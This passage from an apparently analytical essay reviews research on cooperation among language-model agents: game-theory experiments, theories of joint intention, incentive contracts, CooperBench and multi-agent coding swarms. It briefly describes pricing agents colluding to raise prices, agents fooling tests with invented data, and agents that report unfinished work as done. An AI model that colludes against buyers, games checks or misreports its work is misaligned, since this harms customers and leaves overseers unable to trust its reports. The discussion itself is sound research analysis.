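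Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may not be inclined to apply backward induction. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) favours an explanation similar to the second for smaller models, which kept contributing to a group in a round that the researchers had announced as the last. That explanation is less convincing for a frontier model, because it takes only one step of reasoning to see that nobody can punish a defection in the last round.

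Even so, 56.9% is well short of what a fully shared goal would produce. In Affonso's game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. An agent that cared equally about both players' points would cooperate even with a partner that always defects, because cooperating raises their total from 2 to 5.

Another experiment shows the payoff-matching pattern within a single game. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent retaliated when the researchers made its partner defect and cooperated again once the partner had made amends. In the final round, it played its exact best response.

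*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) took an experiment first run on people and repeated it with six language models. The models were told the probability that each game would continue after any given round, which acts as the discount factor. In this game, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if that probability is at least (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or about 0.54.

| Chance of another round | People who cooperated | Models that cooperated |
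|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| 0.75 | 37.6% | 37.8% |

People cooperated more as future rounds became more important, but the models barely did. This doesn't mean the models shared a goal. Claude 3.5 seems to have reacted to the wording of the game. It cooperated every time when the game was described as having no chance of another round, but only 37.5% of the time when it was described as having one round, although the two games are the same.

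These models are old, but *CoopEval* (2026), whose models include GPT-5.2, also found that the discount factor made little difference to cooperation in repeated games. *SODE* (2026) reminded agents of the long run without changing the payoffs or rules. The reminder could raise cooperation with a generous partner, but cooperation still collapsed with an exploitative one.

Keppo and colleagues got a much clearer response from pricing agents based on a DeepSeek model. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two with a discount factor of 0 charged the competitive price. But the agents had instructions to maximise profit at the given discount factor, so the result shows that they can follow an incentive but is little evidence of what they would want without that instruction.

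When Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's past prices from one of two patient sellers, the markup fell from 22% to 7%. This fits cooperation sustained by repeated play, since a seller can't punish a price cut it can't see. But a shared goal could also explain the drop, because sellers with the same goal would still need to see each other's prices to match them. A cleaner test would hide who defected while showing agents everything they need to coordinate.

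The markup also fell, to between 2% and 8%, when a Q-learning program replaced one of the language models. The remaining language model tried to signal cooperation by keeping prices stable, but the program didn't respond. This is weak evidence about motives because the program neither shared a goal with the language model nor understood its signals.

A better test would give an agent a new partner in every round, so that partners could reward or punish its past behavior only by knowing its reputation. *CoopEval* found that reputation was significantly less effective at sustaining cooperation than repeated play with the same partner. Payoff-matching would predict this if the agents doubted that strangers would reward them. But the models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no record yet, which neither account explains.

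*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that models respond to a partner's reputation, past moves and facial expression. In one game, a model took its partner's regretful expression to be genuine but still retaliated, so that the partner wouldn't think it could defect without consequences.

Perrault and Wilder built an environment in which each agent earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits for upkeep every round. An agent whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. In one scenario, the agent has 9 credits, another model has 20, and the agent chooses which tasks both of them will do. The other model never learns there was a choice, so it can't return the favour. Perrault and Wilder conclude that the reasons for models' behaviour differ substantially from one model to another. They also warn that changing how the task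 is described can change a model's behaviour dramatically, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

An agent that passes such a test may still not share a goal with its partner. It may cooperate because it cares about the partner, or because it expects a similar agent to make the same choice. One way to distinguish care for the partner from a shared goal is to put the partner's reward in conflict with the agent's own goal. The agent should then keep helping if it cares about the partner, and stop if it helped only because they wanted the same thing.

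### Long interactions hide the difference

Without such a change, a long interaction can make an agent that wants the joint outcome indistinguishable from one that fears punishment. If the discount factor is high and every action is visible, both will cooperate in every round. By the folk theorem, almost any pattern of cooperation that gives both players more than mutual defection is consistent with self-interest if the players are patient enough.

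Records of cooperation are easy to misread. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treated cooperation in a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma as a departure from the self-interested equilibrium. But the prompts did not state the game's length, and a self-interested player may cooperate throughout if it thinks the game is likely enough to continue. The corrected version therefore reports cooperation rates of 89% to 95% without treating them as evidence of a departure.

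Longer games can also improve results for reasons unrelated to incentives. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents lose nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 completed about 15 tasks in 10 rounds and 80 in 30 rounds, apparently because the extra rounds gave it time to recover from early miscoordination. A researcher who saw only the totals might have attributed the increase to the prospect of future rewards.

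Announcing a last round doesn't remove the ambiguity if the agent doesn't believe the announcement. An agent that suspects someone is recording its choices, or that it will meet similar partners elsewhere, still has a reason to protect its reputation.

### Is a stable incentive enough?

A designer may not need to know why agents cooperate. Keppo and colleagues make this argument about collusion. High prices harm buyers whatever reasoning produced them, and competition authorities already judge firms by their conduct because they can't verify what executives were thinking. The argument also applies to cooperation that people want. If two delivery companies' agents share a loading bay fairly because each expects the other to retaliate if it doesn't, the lorries still get unloaded. Each agent also keeps serving its own company's interests, which it might not do if the two had adopted a common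 goal.

Designers can also use incentives to stop cooperation they don't want. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how this works among people. For example, sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others without immediate detection, and the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing planned price rises. The pricing agents tested by Keppo and colleagues responded to some changes of this kind. Going from two sellers to three raised the markup to 36%, but with five sellers it was only 3%. Cooperation would be harder to stop among agents that all wanted high prices for their own sake, because none of them would want to undercut the rest.

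The argument is strongest when agents interact over a long period and can see what their partners do. It is much weaker when an agent can act unseen, expects the relationship to end, or becomes too powerful for its partners to punish. A designer who relies on incentives has to notice when any of these conditions arises, whereas a shared goal, if the designer had managed to instil it, would keep working without supervision.

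Many AI agents also lack the institutions that keep incentives stable among people. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to, and argues that people need to build new institutions for them. A reputation would have to follow a model re-released under a new name. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer might need to change only 1% of a penalised model's parameters to give it a clean record.

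## Shared goals as commitments and the design of AI teammates

A designer who would rather give agents a shared goal than rely on incentives must do more than give them equal payoffs. Suppose a company asks two coding agents to add search by place to its photo program. The search agent builds the search box, and the location agent writes code that reads, from each picture file, where the photo was taken. Each works on its own copy of the program, and each gets a payoff of 1 if both features work after the company merges the copies, and 0 otherwise.

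Halfway through, the location agent discovers that the program deletes the location from every picture on upload, and that the company forbids changing this. The agent can't do its part, so its payoff will be 0 whether it tells the search agent or stays silent while the search agent spends another day on a search box that will have nothing to search. The two agents' payoffs are identical in every outcome, but they give the location agent no reason to speak up.

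The developer could subtract a penalty from both payoffs for every hour of wasted work. That would fix this case, but only because the developer had thought of it. Several theories of teamwork instead derive the duty to speak up from a commitment. Team reasoning explains how agents arrive at a joint plan, while these theories deal more with what happens to the plan when something goes wrong.

### Plans that fit together

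In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman set out conditions for "shared cooperative activity", such as singing a duet. Hoffman (2003) summarises the three main features in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*:

- **Mutual responsiveness.** Each agent adjusts its plans and actions to the other's. If the search agent decides to search by city name, the location agent produces city names and not map coordinates.
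- **Commitment to the joint activity.** Each agent intends that the two of them give users a search by place, and not just that its own code runs.
- **Commitment to mutual support.** Each agent is ready to help the other do its part. Bratman asks only for help in some circumstances, since few partners would help at any price.

The agents' individual plans must also mesh, meaning that they can all succeed together. The search agent doesn't need to know how the location agent reads a file, but the two can't both rewrite the same function in different ways.

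In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) builds shared intention from the intentions of individuals. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston if each intends that they travel there together, and that this happen partly because of the other's intention, through plans that mesh and responses to each other. Each must also keep the intention only as long as the other does, and all this must be more or less out in the open. The requirement about the other's intention rules out getting a companion to Boston by locking them in the boot of the car. It would also rule out a search agent ensuring the joint result by overwriting the location agent's files.

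Meeting these conditions takes more than strategic skill. People on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to one another to avoid colliding, but they aren't walking together. Equal payoffs aren't required, though. Bratman allows the two travellers to have quite different reasons for going to Boston. Similarly, the coding agents can share an intention to get the search working even though one's developer may want happier users and the other's may want a good reference.

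Hoffman doubts that anyone can intend what someone else does. Bratman replies that each partner has enough control over whether the joint activity happens, because each can count on the other's intention lasting as long as their own. That seems a fair answer for two willing partners, but it relies on each knowing when the other has given up.

Here the account gives the location agent little guidance. As long as the agent intends the joint result, consistent planning requires it to help the search agent. Once it believes the result is impossible, it can't rationally keep intending that result, so it loses this reason to help. It may still owe the search agent a warning because of a promise or ordinary decency. But Bratman treats such obligations as separate from the shared intention, and argues that a string quartet could play well together even if all its members denied owing one another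 anything.

### The duty to tell the others

The computer scientists Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes put this problem at the centre of their theory in *On Acting Together* (1990). They describe two drivers, A and B, who form a convoy. Both intend that A will lead the way until B recognises the route home, and each knows that the other intends this. If A realises that it doesn't know where B lives, it has to drop the intention, and nothing in the arrangement stops it from speeding off. If B recognises the road, it can pull over to enjoy the scenery without telling A.

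A convoy of considerate drivers can break up too, because each driver knows that the other might privately have finished or given up. If B stops because of a fault in the car, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop.

The proposed solution is called a joint persistent goal. Write p for the goal, here that both features work in the merged program, and q for the reason for having it, here that the company wants search by place. An agent has a weak goal concerning p if one of the following is true:

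1. It doesn't believe that p is true yet, and it wants p to become true.
2. It believes that p is true, and it wants the two agents to believe this mutually.
3. It believes that p will never be true, and it wants the two agents to believe this mutually.

(Mutual belief is like common knowledge, except that what the agents believe may be false.) Two agents then have a joint persistent goal to achieve p, relative to q, if:

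1. they mutually believe that p is not yet true;
2. they mutually believe that both want p to become true; and
3. they go on mutually believing that each has at least a weak goal concerning p, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

The definition needs the weak goal because an agent can't keep pursuing something it believes to be impossible. The location agent therefore could not keep wanting p until both agents mutually believed that the matter was settled. Instead, it gives up p and takes on the goal of making the impossibility mutually believed, which it keeps until it succeeds. Levesque and colleagues prove this as a theorem, along with a matching one for success, so an agent that finishes the job must also say so.

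In the 1990 definition, the agents may drop the goal once they mutually believe that q is false, but the definition does not explicitly require an agent that learns this alone to tell the others. The later form of the theory, described in lecture slides by the computer scientist Peter Stone, adds that requirement. If the location agent learns that the company no longer wants to search by place, it must tell the search agent that their work has become irrelevant.

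The search agent has a less obvious duty to keep working even if it suspects that its partner has stopped. Levesque and colleagues argue that it can rely on its partner to tell it if the work is futile, and that joint projects would collapse if agents gave up at the first suspicion. They compare giving up early with defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) make the more general point that agents accept some overhead in return for sharing work in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings.

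The theory assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief about the state of things. This is a strong assumption because, as Halpern and Moses's example of the generals shows, agents cannot create common knowledge through messages that may get lost. Read strictly, the theory might never let the location agent fulfil its duty. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, show by example that agents can act jointly without common belief. They propose a variant of common belief, tied to the moments when the agents act, that is in a sense both necessary and sufficient for joint behavior. For two coding agents, a status file that both are sure to read before every step would probably be enough.

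A more serious limitation is that agents have no joint commitment if one doubts the other's sincerity. If the search agent suspects that the location agent never cared about the joint result, there is no mutual belief and so no joint persistent goal, even if the location agent is sincere. Levesque and colleagues define joint commitment but acknowledge that they offer no way to detect deception or to recognise a true commitment.

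### Repairing the plan instead of abandoning it

Reporting that something is impossible is useful, but a good teammate would also look for another way. That search is easier to describe in the theory of SharedPlans, which Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner began and Grosz and Kraus extended in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (1996).

In their main example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate makes the starter, Dan makes the lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Kate and Dan have a collaborative plan if they agree on at least part of a recipe for the whole dinner, each intends that the dinner get made and that the other succeed with their part, and they have plans for the separate parts. Dan intends *to* make the lasagne and intends *that* Kate's starter turn out well. The second kind of intention keeps him from taking the only pan when Kate needs it, even though he doesn't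 plan to cook the starter himself.

The plan can be incomplete. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without having found a recipe. If she then finds she can't make them, the plan becomes less complete but doesn't end, because she still intends that there be a dinner. In the theory, this intention leads her to consider anything that might help, such as telling Dan, asking for advice or getting someone else to make them.

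The location agent discovered that reading places from the picture files is impossible, but there may still be a way to let users search by place. If the agent still intends for users to be able to search, it has a reason to tell the search agent and also to suggest a substitute, such as asking users to type in where they took each picture. An agent whose goal covered only the two features as assigned would report the failure and stop.

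Grosz and Kraus find the duty to communicate that a joint persistent goal imposes too rigid. Their agents may drop an intention for many reasons, including a shortage of resources, and telling the others is only one option. An agent that leaves the project altogether will explain itself only if it has another reason to, such as hoping to work with the same partners again. Grosz and Kraus point out that designers can build agents that behave either way.

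For the photo program, the rigid rule seems the better default. Sending a message takes little effort, and the search agent could lose a day's work without it. The case for the rule would be weaker in a project with hundreds of agents, where messages to everyone about every dropped intention could take more time to read than they saved.

### Turning the theories into requirements

Grosz and Kraus intended their formulas as a specification for people who design agents, not as a program to run. Researchers who worked on cockpits and control rooms reached similar requirements from another direction, by studying how machines let people down. In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) list four things that joint activity needs:

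- **A Basic Compact**, which is an agreement, often unspoken, to work together. Those who enter it may have to put their own short-term goals aside, and they must signal if they intend to drop out.
- **Mutual predictability.** Nobody can plan their own part without a fair idea of what the others will do.
- **Mutual directability.** Participants can change one another's actions as conditions and priorities change.
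- **Common ground**, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the participants share and keep repairing.

Common ground takes more than making information available. During an army exercise, staff entered a critical event on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one officer had noticed it, and telephoned to make sure.

The Compact is looser than a joint persistent goal. Cohen and Levesque deny that ordinary traffic involves teamwork, but Klein and colleagues allow that motorway drivers who each just want a safe journey can be party to a Compact. A driver rushing someone to hospital may have good reason to break traffic rules, and can switch on the hazard lights to warn others that the car is no longer predictable.

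Klein and colleagues want teammates to report trouble earlier than a joint persistent goal requires. Under such a goal, the duty to report begins when an agent believes that the goal is impossible, which may be too late. When ice on a wing makes an aircraft's lift uneven, the autopilot can compensate without the crew noticing. When the autopilot nears its limit, the crew may have to take over suddenly and unprepared. A good teammate would have mentioned the difficulty earlier. Alarms with fixed thresholds are a poor substitute because they tend to go off too early or too late. The location agent could likewise report that the first fifty pictures it opened had no location in them, well before it knew why.

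Some of the requirements conflict. An agent that adapts to its partner's way of working becomes harder to predict, and the partner may then be less willing to adapt in return. Teammates also have to limit the time they spend on signalling and monitoring.

Klein and colleagues doubted that any automation foreseeable at the time could fully enter into the kind of Compact people have with each other. The best they could imagine was an agent that took part as a young child or a novice might, taking language literally and missing nuances. Language-model agents no longer fit part of that description, since they can discuss goals and divide up work in ordinary language, but acting on what they have discussed is a separate ability.

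#### Coactive design

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) proposes coactive design, which starts from what the members of a team need from each other. Engineers often ask instead how much autonomy a machine should have, on a scale from a person deciding everything to a computer acting alone. The paper argues that this is the wrong starting point. Almost any machine counts as autonomous if the task is small enough. For example, a self-driving car that completes a test course is fully autonomous on that course, but it can't go out and buy groceries.

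Some of these dependencies are hard, meaning one activity can't happen without another. For example, search by place can't work without places. Others are soft, such as a warning that someone is running late or an offer to pick something up on the way. The work could get done without them, but Johnson and colleagues suggest that handling them well separates great teams from good ones. A designer lists both kinds for every step, in both directions, before deciding what each party should do.

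Johnson and colleagues name directability, transparency and predictability among the qualities that making a machine more independent won't provide. Later work on coactive design usually speaks of observability in place of transparency. Applied to the two coding agents, the three requirements are quite concrete:

| Requirement | What each agent needs | In the photo program |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | To see the relevant parts of the other's progress and plans | The search agent can see that no picture has yielded a location so far |
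| Predictability | To anticipate what the other will do | The search agent can count on finding city names in an agreed place |
| Directability | To influence what the other does | The location agent can ask the search agent to pause, or to search typed-in places instead |

None of these requires equal payoffs. They also reveal little about whether an agent wants the project to succeed, because a spy could be observable, predictable and directable for as long as that suited its purposes.

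Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) gives similar advice. It recommends a written list of who does what, discussions and decisions that every agent can search, and a long-term goal that people set and share with the agents. Agents get more freedom on each type of task as they prove reliable at it. The article draws on the company's own practice and does not compare it with teams that worked differently, so it is better evidence of what people now do with agents than of how much each measure helps.

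### Agents as workers with interests of their own

All these accounts start with an agent that is willing to join in. In *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), Nicole Immorlica and Inbal Talgam-Cohen, who work between economics and computer science, do not assume this willingness. They recommend treating an AI as a rational, strategic player, and they model its utility as what the user pays minus what the work costs. Algorithms coordinate such agents by assigning tasks and resources, and contracts then secure their cooperation by giving them an incentive to put the common goal first.

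One example of coordination is dividing a budget among the parts of a software project. Language models are fairly good at predicting what a task needs but worse at finding the best division. The proposed method therefore has a model estimate how the quality of each part rises with spending, then uses a standard optimisation algorithm to divide the budget. In tests, this method kept more of the quality achievable with an unlimited budget than letting the model divide the budget itself. The advantage grew as budgets got tighter and projects got harder.

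Another example is how to group the steps of a job. If an AI does several steps in a row, a person has to check only the last one, so giving the AI the whole chain can be worthwhile even if it isn't the best worker for each step. Using an algorithm of this kind, the company might well have given the photo search to one agent instead of splitting it between two. The theories of joint commitment don't address this choice, because they apply only once a team exists.

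Contracts deal with the problem that the company can't see how hard an agent is trying. Suppose careful work on the location feature costs the agent's provider $3 and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless work costs $1 and succeeds half the time. If the company pays w for code that passes its tests, careful work is at least as profitable when

0.9w − 3 ≥ 0.5w − 1,

which means that w must be at least $5. Paying by the hour or by the amount of text would give no such incentive, and could reward an agent for being slow or wordy.

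Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a more refined contract for a service that can answer a request with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o without the user knowing which. The contract pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking it. Another model inspects only the short answers, and the contract pays $0.47 for those that compare well with a reference answer. The user's expected benefit is 14% higher than under the best simpler contract. These are old models, and the calculation assumes the service responds to money as the theory predicts.

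It is uncertain whether AI agents respond in this way. As evidence that they do, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex tasks. Claude Code's creator attributed the decline to two changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to a middle level. The changes may have saved the provider money, but people made them, so they are little evidence that the agent itself was seeking a profit. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that their assumption partly treats agents and their providers as one, which is reasonable for setting prices but less useful for predicting what an agent will do for its partner in the middle of a task.

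When the feature is impossible to build, payment for code that works gives the location agent no more reason to say so than the equal payoffs did. The company can add a reward for reporting that the job can't be done. But at w = $5, a reward above $1.50 would tempt an agent that could do the job to report a problem that didn't exist, because it expects only $1.50 in profit from doing the work. With a reward of $1, an agent facing an impossible job would earn more by cheating if it could fool the tests more than one time in five, perhaps by filling in invented places.

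A contract can therefore reproduce the duty to report only for events that the company foresaw and can check. A joint commitment would also cover unforeseen events, but the company can't enforce it or be sure that it exists.

### Two coding agents in practice

Teams of real agents can show whether willingness is the main problem. *CooperBench*, released by Khatua, Zhu and colleagues in January 2026, contains 652 tasks much like the photo program, drawn from 12 popular open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. In each task, two agents start from the same code and add one feature apiece. The features are compatible, and people have written a joint solution that passes every test, but in 77.3% of the tasks the natural ways of writing the two features clash.

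Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on a separate machine. The agents can message each other at any time and may divide the work differently. Each can take up to 100 actions. The evaluation program then merges their code, and a small language model resolves trivial conflicts such as differences in formatting. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

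Khatua and colleagues define cooperation as working towards a shared goal while being ready to help beyond one's own job. In the terms used here, the benchmark mainly measures coordination, because the assignments don't conflict and neither agent gains from the other's failure.

For comparison, a single agent received both assignments. The five models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. MiniMax-M2 showed a similar relative loss. The Qwen models lost less, but only because their success rates were already much lower with a single agent. The gap between pairs and single agents was largest for tasks of medium difficulty.

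On 46 tasks, the success rate fell as agents were added, from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added another feature that had to work, that alone may explain part of the drop. If features succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, all three would work about 57% of the time and all four about 47%. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that the agents also interfered with each other, though the sample is small.

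#### Talking without coordinating

The agents used up to a fifth of their actions to communicate, but their success rate was not significantly different when they couldn't communicate. For most of the models, messages did reduce merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Mentioning specific files and line numbers was also associated with fewer conflicts.

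Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement about where to edit from agreement about what to build. In one case, two agents carefully divided the lines of a file but never discussed which values their code should use, so the merged program failed. The search and location agents could fail the same way if they stayed out of each other's files but one stored city names and the other searched for coordinates.

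To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations about the partner | 42% | An agent heard exactly what code its partner would add, then carried on as if that code would not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promised to add a check and later reported it done, but the merged code didn't contain it |
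| Communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

The largest group fits poorly with the theories of joint commitment. These theories require the location agent to report that its part is impossible, and they assume the report will change what the search agent believes and does. In these runs, the partner had the information but didn't use it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to this by teaching models to distrust claims they can't verify, since an agent on a separate machine can't verify what its partner has done. They did not test this hypothesis.

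The results don't support the economic view much either. An agent that forgets its partner's code isn't obviously saving effort, and better incentives would not help it remember. But the three categories did not include withholding effort, so a reader who looked only for these causes would have missed it. A broken promise could also have either explanation. An agent that reports unfinished work as done may have lost track, or it may have learned that such reports are well received.

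Some pairs coordinated well without special instructions. In some cases, both agents explicitly confirmed who would do what or divided a file by line numbers. In others, one agent offered the other a choice between two complete plans. Each method turned a vague intention into a promise the partner could rely on. Khatua and colleagues take these rare successes as a sign that the models were able to coordinate but didn't do so reliably. They recommend rewarding coordination in training and giving agents simple ways to prove what they have done, such as pasting in the first line of a new function.

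All five models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by much more capable ones, so the 25% is weak evidence of how often current agents succeed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers had sent agents to fix 500 bugs independently. That shows how much work agents can now take on, but separate bugs may need little coordination. The comparison between one agent and two will stay useful longer than the 25% figure, because a developer can repeat it with any model. If one agent still does better, a team has little benefit unless the work is too large for one agent or has to finish sooner.

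### Does a teammate need intentions?

Klein and colleagues require agents to understand and accept the team's goals, and Levesque and colleagues define joint commitment entirely in terms of beliefs and goals. Read strictly, these accounts would exclude any machine that has no beliefs. Bratman's account is less restrictive, because its conditions for shared intention are meant to be sufficient, not necessary, and another mechanism could serve the same function. Bratman also identifies intentions by what they do. An agent that intends something looks for ways to achieve it, rules out conflicting plans and tends not to reconsider without good reason. A coding agent that reliably behaved this way would have an intention in that sense, whether or not it had any experiences.

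Someone who only wants the photo search to work may think the behaviour is enough. The company can check whether an agent keeps its promises, answers questions, and reports when its part is finished, impossible or no longer wanted. A short program could produce some of this behaviour by sending a message whenever a test fails.

That program would do badly if the problem took another form. Suppose the company's test pictures still contain their locations, and only the pictures that users upload have lost them. The location agent's code then passes every test, so the rule triggers no message. An agent that tracked whether users could search by place would notice that they couldn't and say so. Nandi and Eliott's harvesting robots have the same weakness as the program.

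A teammate may therefore need to meet only the behavioural duties, but meeting them in situations that nobody listed in advance seems to require something that functions like an intention. Researchers can test for this without settling whether machines have minds. They could let one agent discover partway through the task, without its partner knowing, that its feature can't be built. They could then see whether it tells its partner, whether the partner changes course, and whether the two find another way to give users what they need. *CooperBench* can't yet answer those questions, because it includes only pairs of features that can be built.

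## What groups of language-model agents do when measured

*CooperBench* counts how often two agents' merged code passes its tests. Researchers have also measured how well agents' moves predict one another, how much of a team's work is used, what each user gets, and whether a very large team can finish a single job. These measures reflect different ideas of coordination, and a group can do well on one and badly on another.

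### Information that only the group has

Suppose the two travel assistants each toss a coin to choose between the first and second week of May, and the trip works only if they choose the same week. Knowing one assistant's choice doesn't help predict whether the trip will work, because the odds are still even, but knowing both choices is enough to tell. In information theory, learning which of two equally likely outcomes occurred provides one bit of information. Each choice alone therefore provides 0 bits about whether the trip will work, and the two together provide 1 bit.

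Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call information synergistic if it is available only from several sources taken together. Redundant information is available from more than one source separately, as when both assistants hold a copy of the same flight confirmation. Unique information is available from one source alone. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, information decomposition splits the total into four parts:

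I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy.

The information that X₁ carries by itself, I(X₁; Y), is the redundancy plus the part unique to X₁, and the same goes for X₂. This gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers need one more rule. A common one sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). For the coin-tossing assistants both are 0, so the whole bit is synergy. Other rules can give different answers in more complicated cases, and Riedl and Rosas accept that no rule is best for every purpose.

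High synergy doesn't mean that agents are coordinating well. The coin-tossing assistants miss each other half the time, yet their synergy is as high as it can be. If both always chose the first week, the synergy would be 0, because the outcome would never vary and there would be nothing to predict.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied information decomposition to a game that other researchers had run with people. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see one another's guesses or know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was "too high" or "too low".

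Agents that all reason alike do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. Suppose the target is 57 and all ten agents guess 5. The total of 50 is too low, so they all move up to 6, and the new total of 60 is too high. If they all go back to 5, they can alternate forever. To hit 57, seven agents have to guess 6 while three guess 5, but the rules don't assign agents to either group. In preliminary runs with GPT-4.1, each additional agent cut the odds of success by about 8%. Making the model's answers more random raised the odds, plausibly because it kept the agents from all changing their guesses in the same way.

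In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only instructions for the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an age, an occupation, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to "think about what other agents might do" and how the agent's own guess might affect the result. For every pair of agents, Riedl calculated how much information their current guesses gave about their next ones and split this information into its parts.

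Synergy was above the level expected by chance under all three prompts. Personas made the agents differ from one another in more stable ways, with some consistently guessing lower than others, and the third prompt sharpened these differences. Under the third prompt alone, the guesses of three agents taken together carried much information about how far off the group would be in the next round. But the groups' success rate at the game did not differ significantly between prompts.

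The interaction between redundancy and synergy predicted success (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014), but neither predicted it alone. Riedl estimates that more redundancy makes synergy 27% more useful, and vice versa.

Riedl and Rosas interpret redundancy as alignment on a goal and synergy as complementary roles. On that reading, the result supports the view that groups need both alignment and coordination. In the example, all ten agents would respond to "too low" by trying to raise the total, and they would divide the increase among themselves.

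The first half of this interpretation is doubtful. All ten agents had the same goal under every prompt, so a difference in redundancy between two groups can't reflect different goals. Redundancy measures how far the agents' guesses carried the same information. Rivals can also be redundant, as when two traders on opposite sides of a bet watch the same price reports and so hold much the same information about the next price. Synergy is somewhat closer to the idea of complementary roles, but the coin-tossing assistants have plenty of synergy without having roles.

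The result also comes from a single task, and Riedl notes that redundancy and synergy develop alongside performance, which makes it hard to tell what causes what. Three other capable models behaved much like GPT-4.1, while the small Llama 3.1 8B largely failed to stop alternating. One of the capable models, Qwen3, sometimes fell into endless reasoning, in some cases because it tried to model partners that were modelling it, which is the same regress that players face in Hi-Lo.

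Anthropic has tested more directly whether agents use what only one of them knows. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example when hiring someone or buying property. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, while the facts showing it was wrong were each known to only one agent. The agents could discuss the choice before voting. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents in each group shared a goal and together had all the facts they needed, but most groups chose the option favored by the facts all their members already knew.

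### Merged changes and shared files

Programmers who share a project usually propose each change as a pull request, which takes effect when someone merges it into the main version. Conflicting changes can't all be merged without edits, so the share of pull requests that get merged is a rough measure of how well a team's work fits together.

Anthropic used this measure on swarms of 10 to 80 Claude agents, each of which had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. It made little difference whether the agents were told only to form teams and work with each other, were given a list of teams to form, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing, or had a "CEO" agent that handed out assignments.

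Anthropic also measured code sharing. For one agent and one file, this is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is an average across files, in which a file counts for more if the agent wrote more of it. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another scores

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.23.

An agent that never touches a shared file scores 0. The five models fell into three groups:

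| Models | Pull requests merged | How the agents worked |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, and a much smaller share in larger swarms | They changed the same files, and often abandoned changes that conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Each agent kept largely to its own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | The agents changed one another's files and still got their work merged |

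In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this backlog by keeping their agents' work separate, since changes can't clash if only one agent edits each file. In Anthropic's view, these models dealt with the problem by hardly working together.

That may be too harsh. Giving each file one owner is ordinary engineering practice and, by Malone and Crowston's definition, a good way to manage dependencies. It fails when the files have to work together and nobody has agreed how. This happened to the *CooperBench* agents that agreed on who would edit which lines of a file but not on the values their code would use. Merge rates and code sharing don't show whether agents divided the work sensibly or just had no contact.

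Sonnet 5 was the only model that combined a high merge rate with work on shared files. Its agents must have prevented or resolved clashes, but we can't tell how from these two figures. Code sharing was low for every model, so Sonnet 5's was high only relative to the others.

Every model built bad games. The games didn't run at human speed, had inscrutable interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games and their need for human direction. The agents' changes could therefore fit together well and still produce a game that nobody would want to play.

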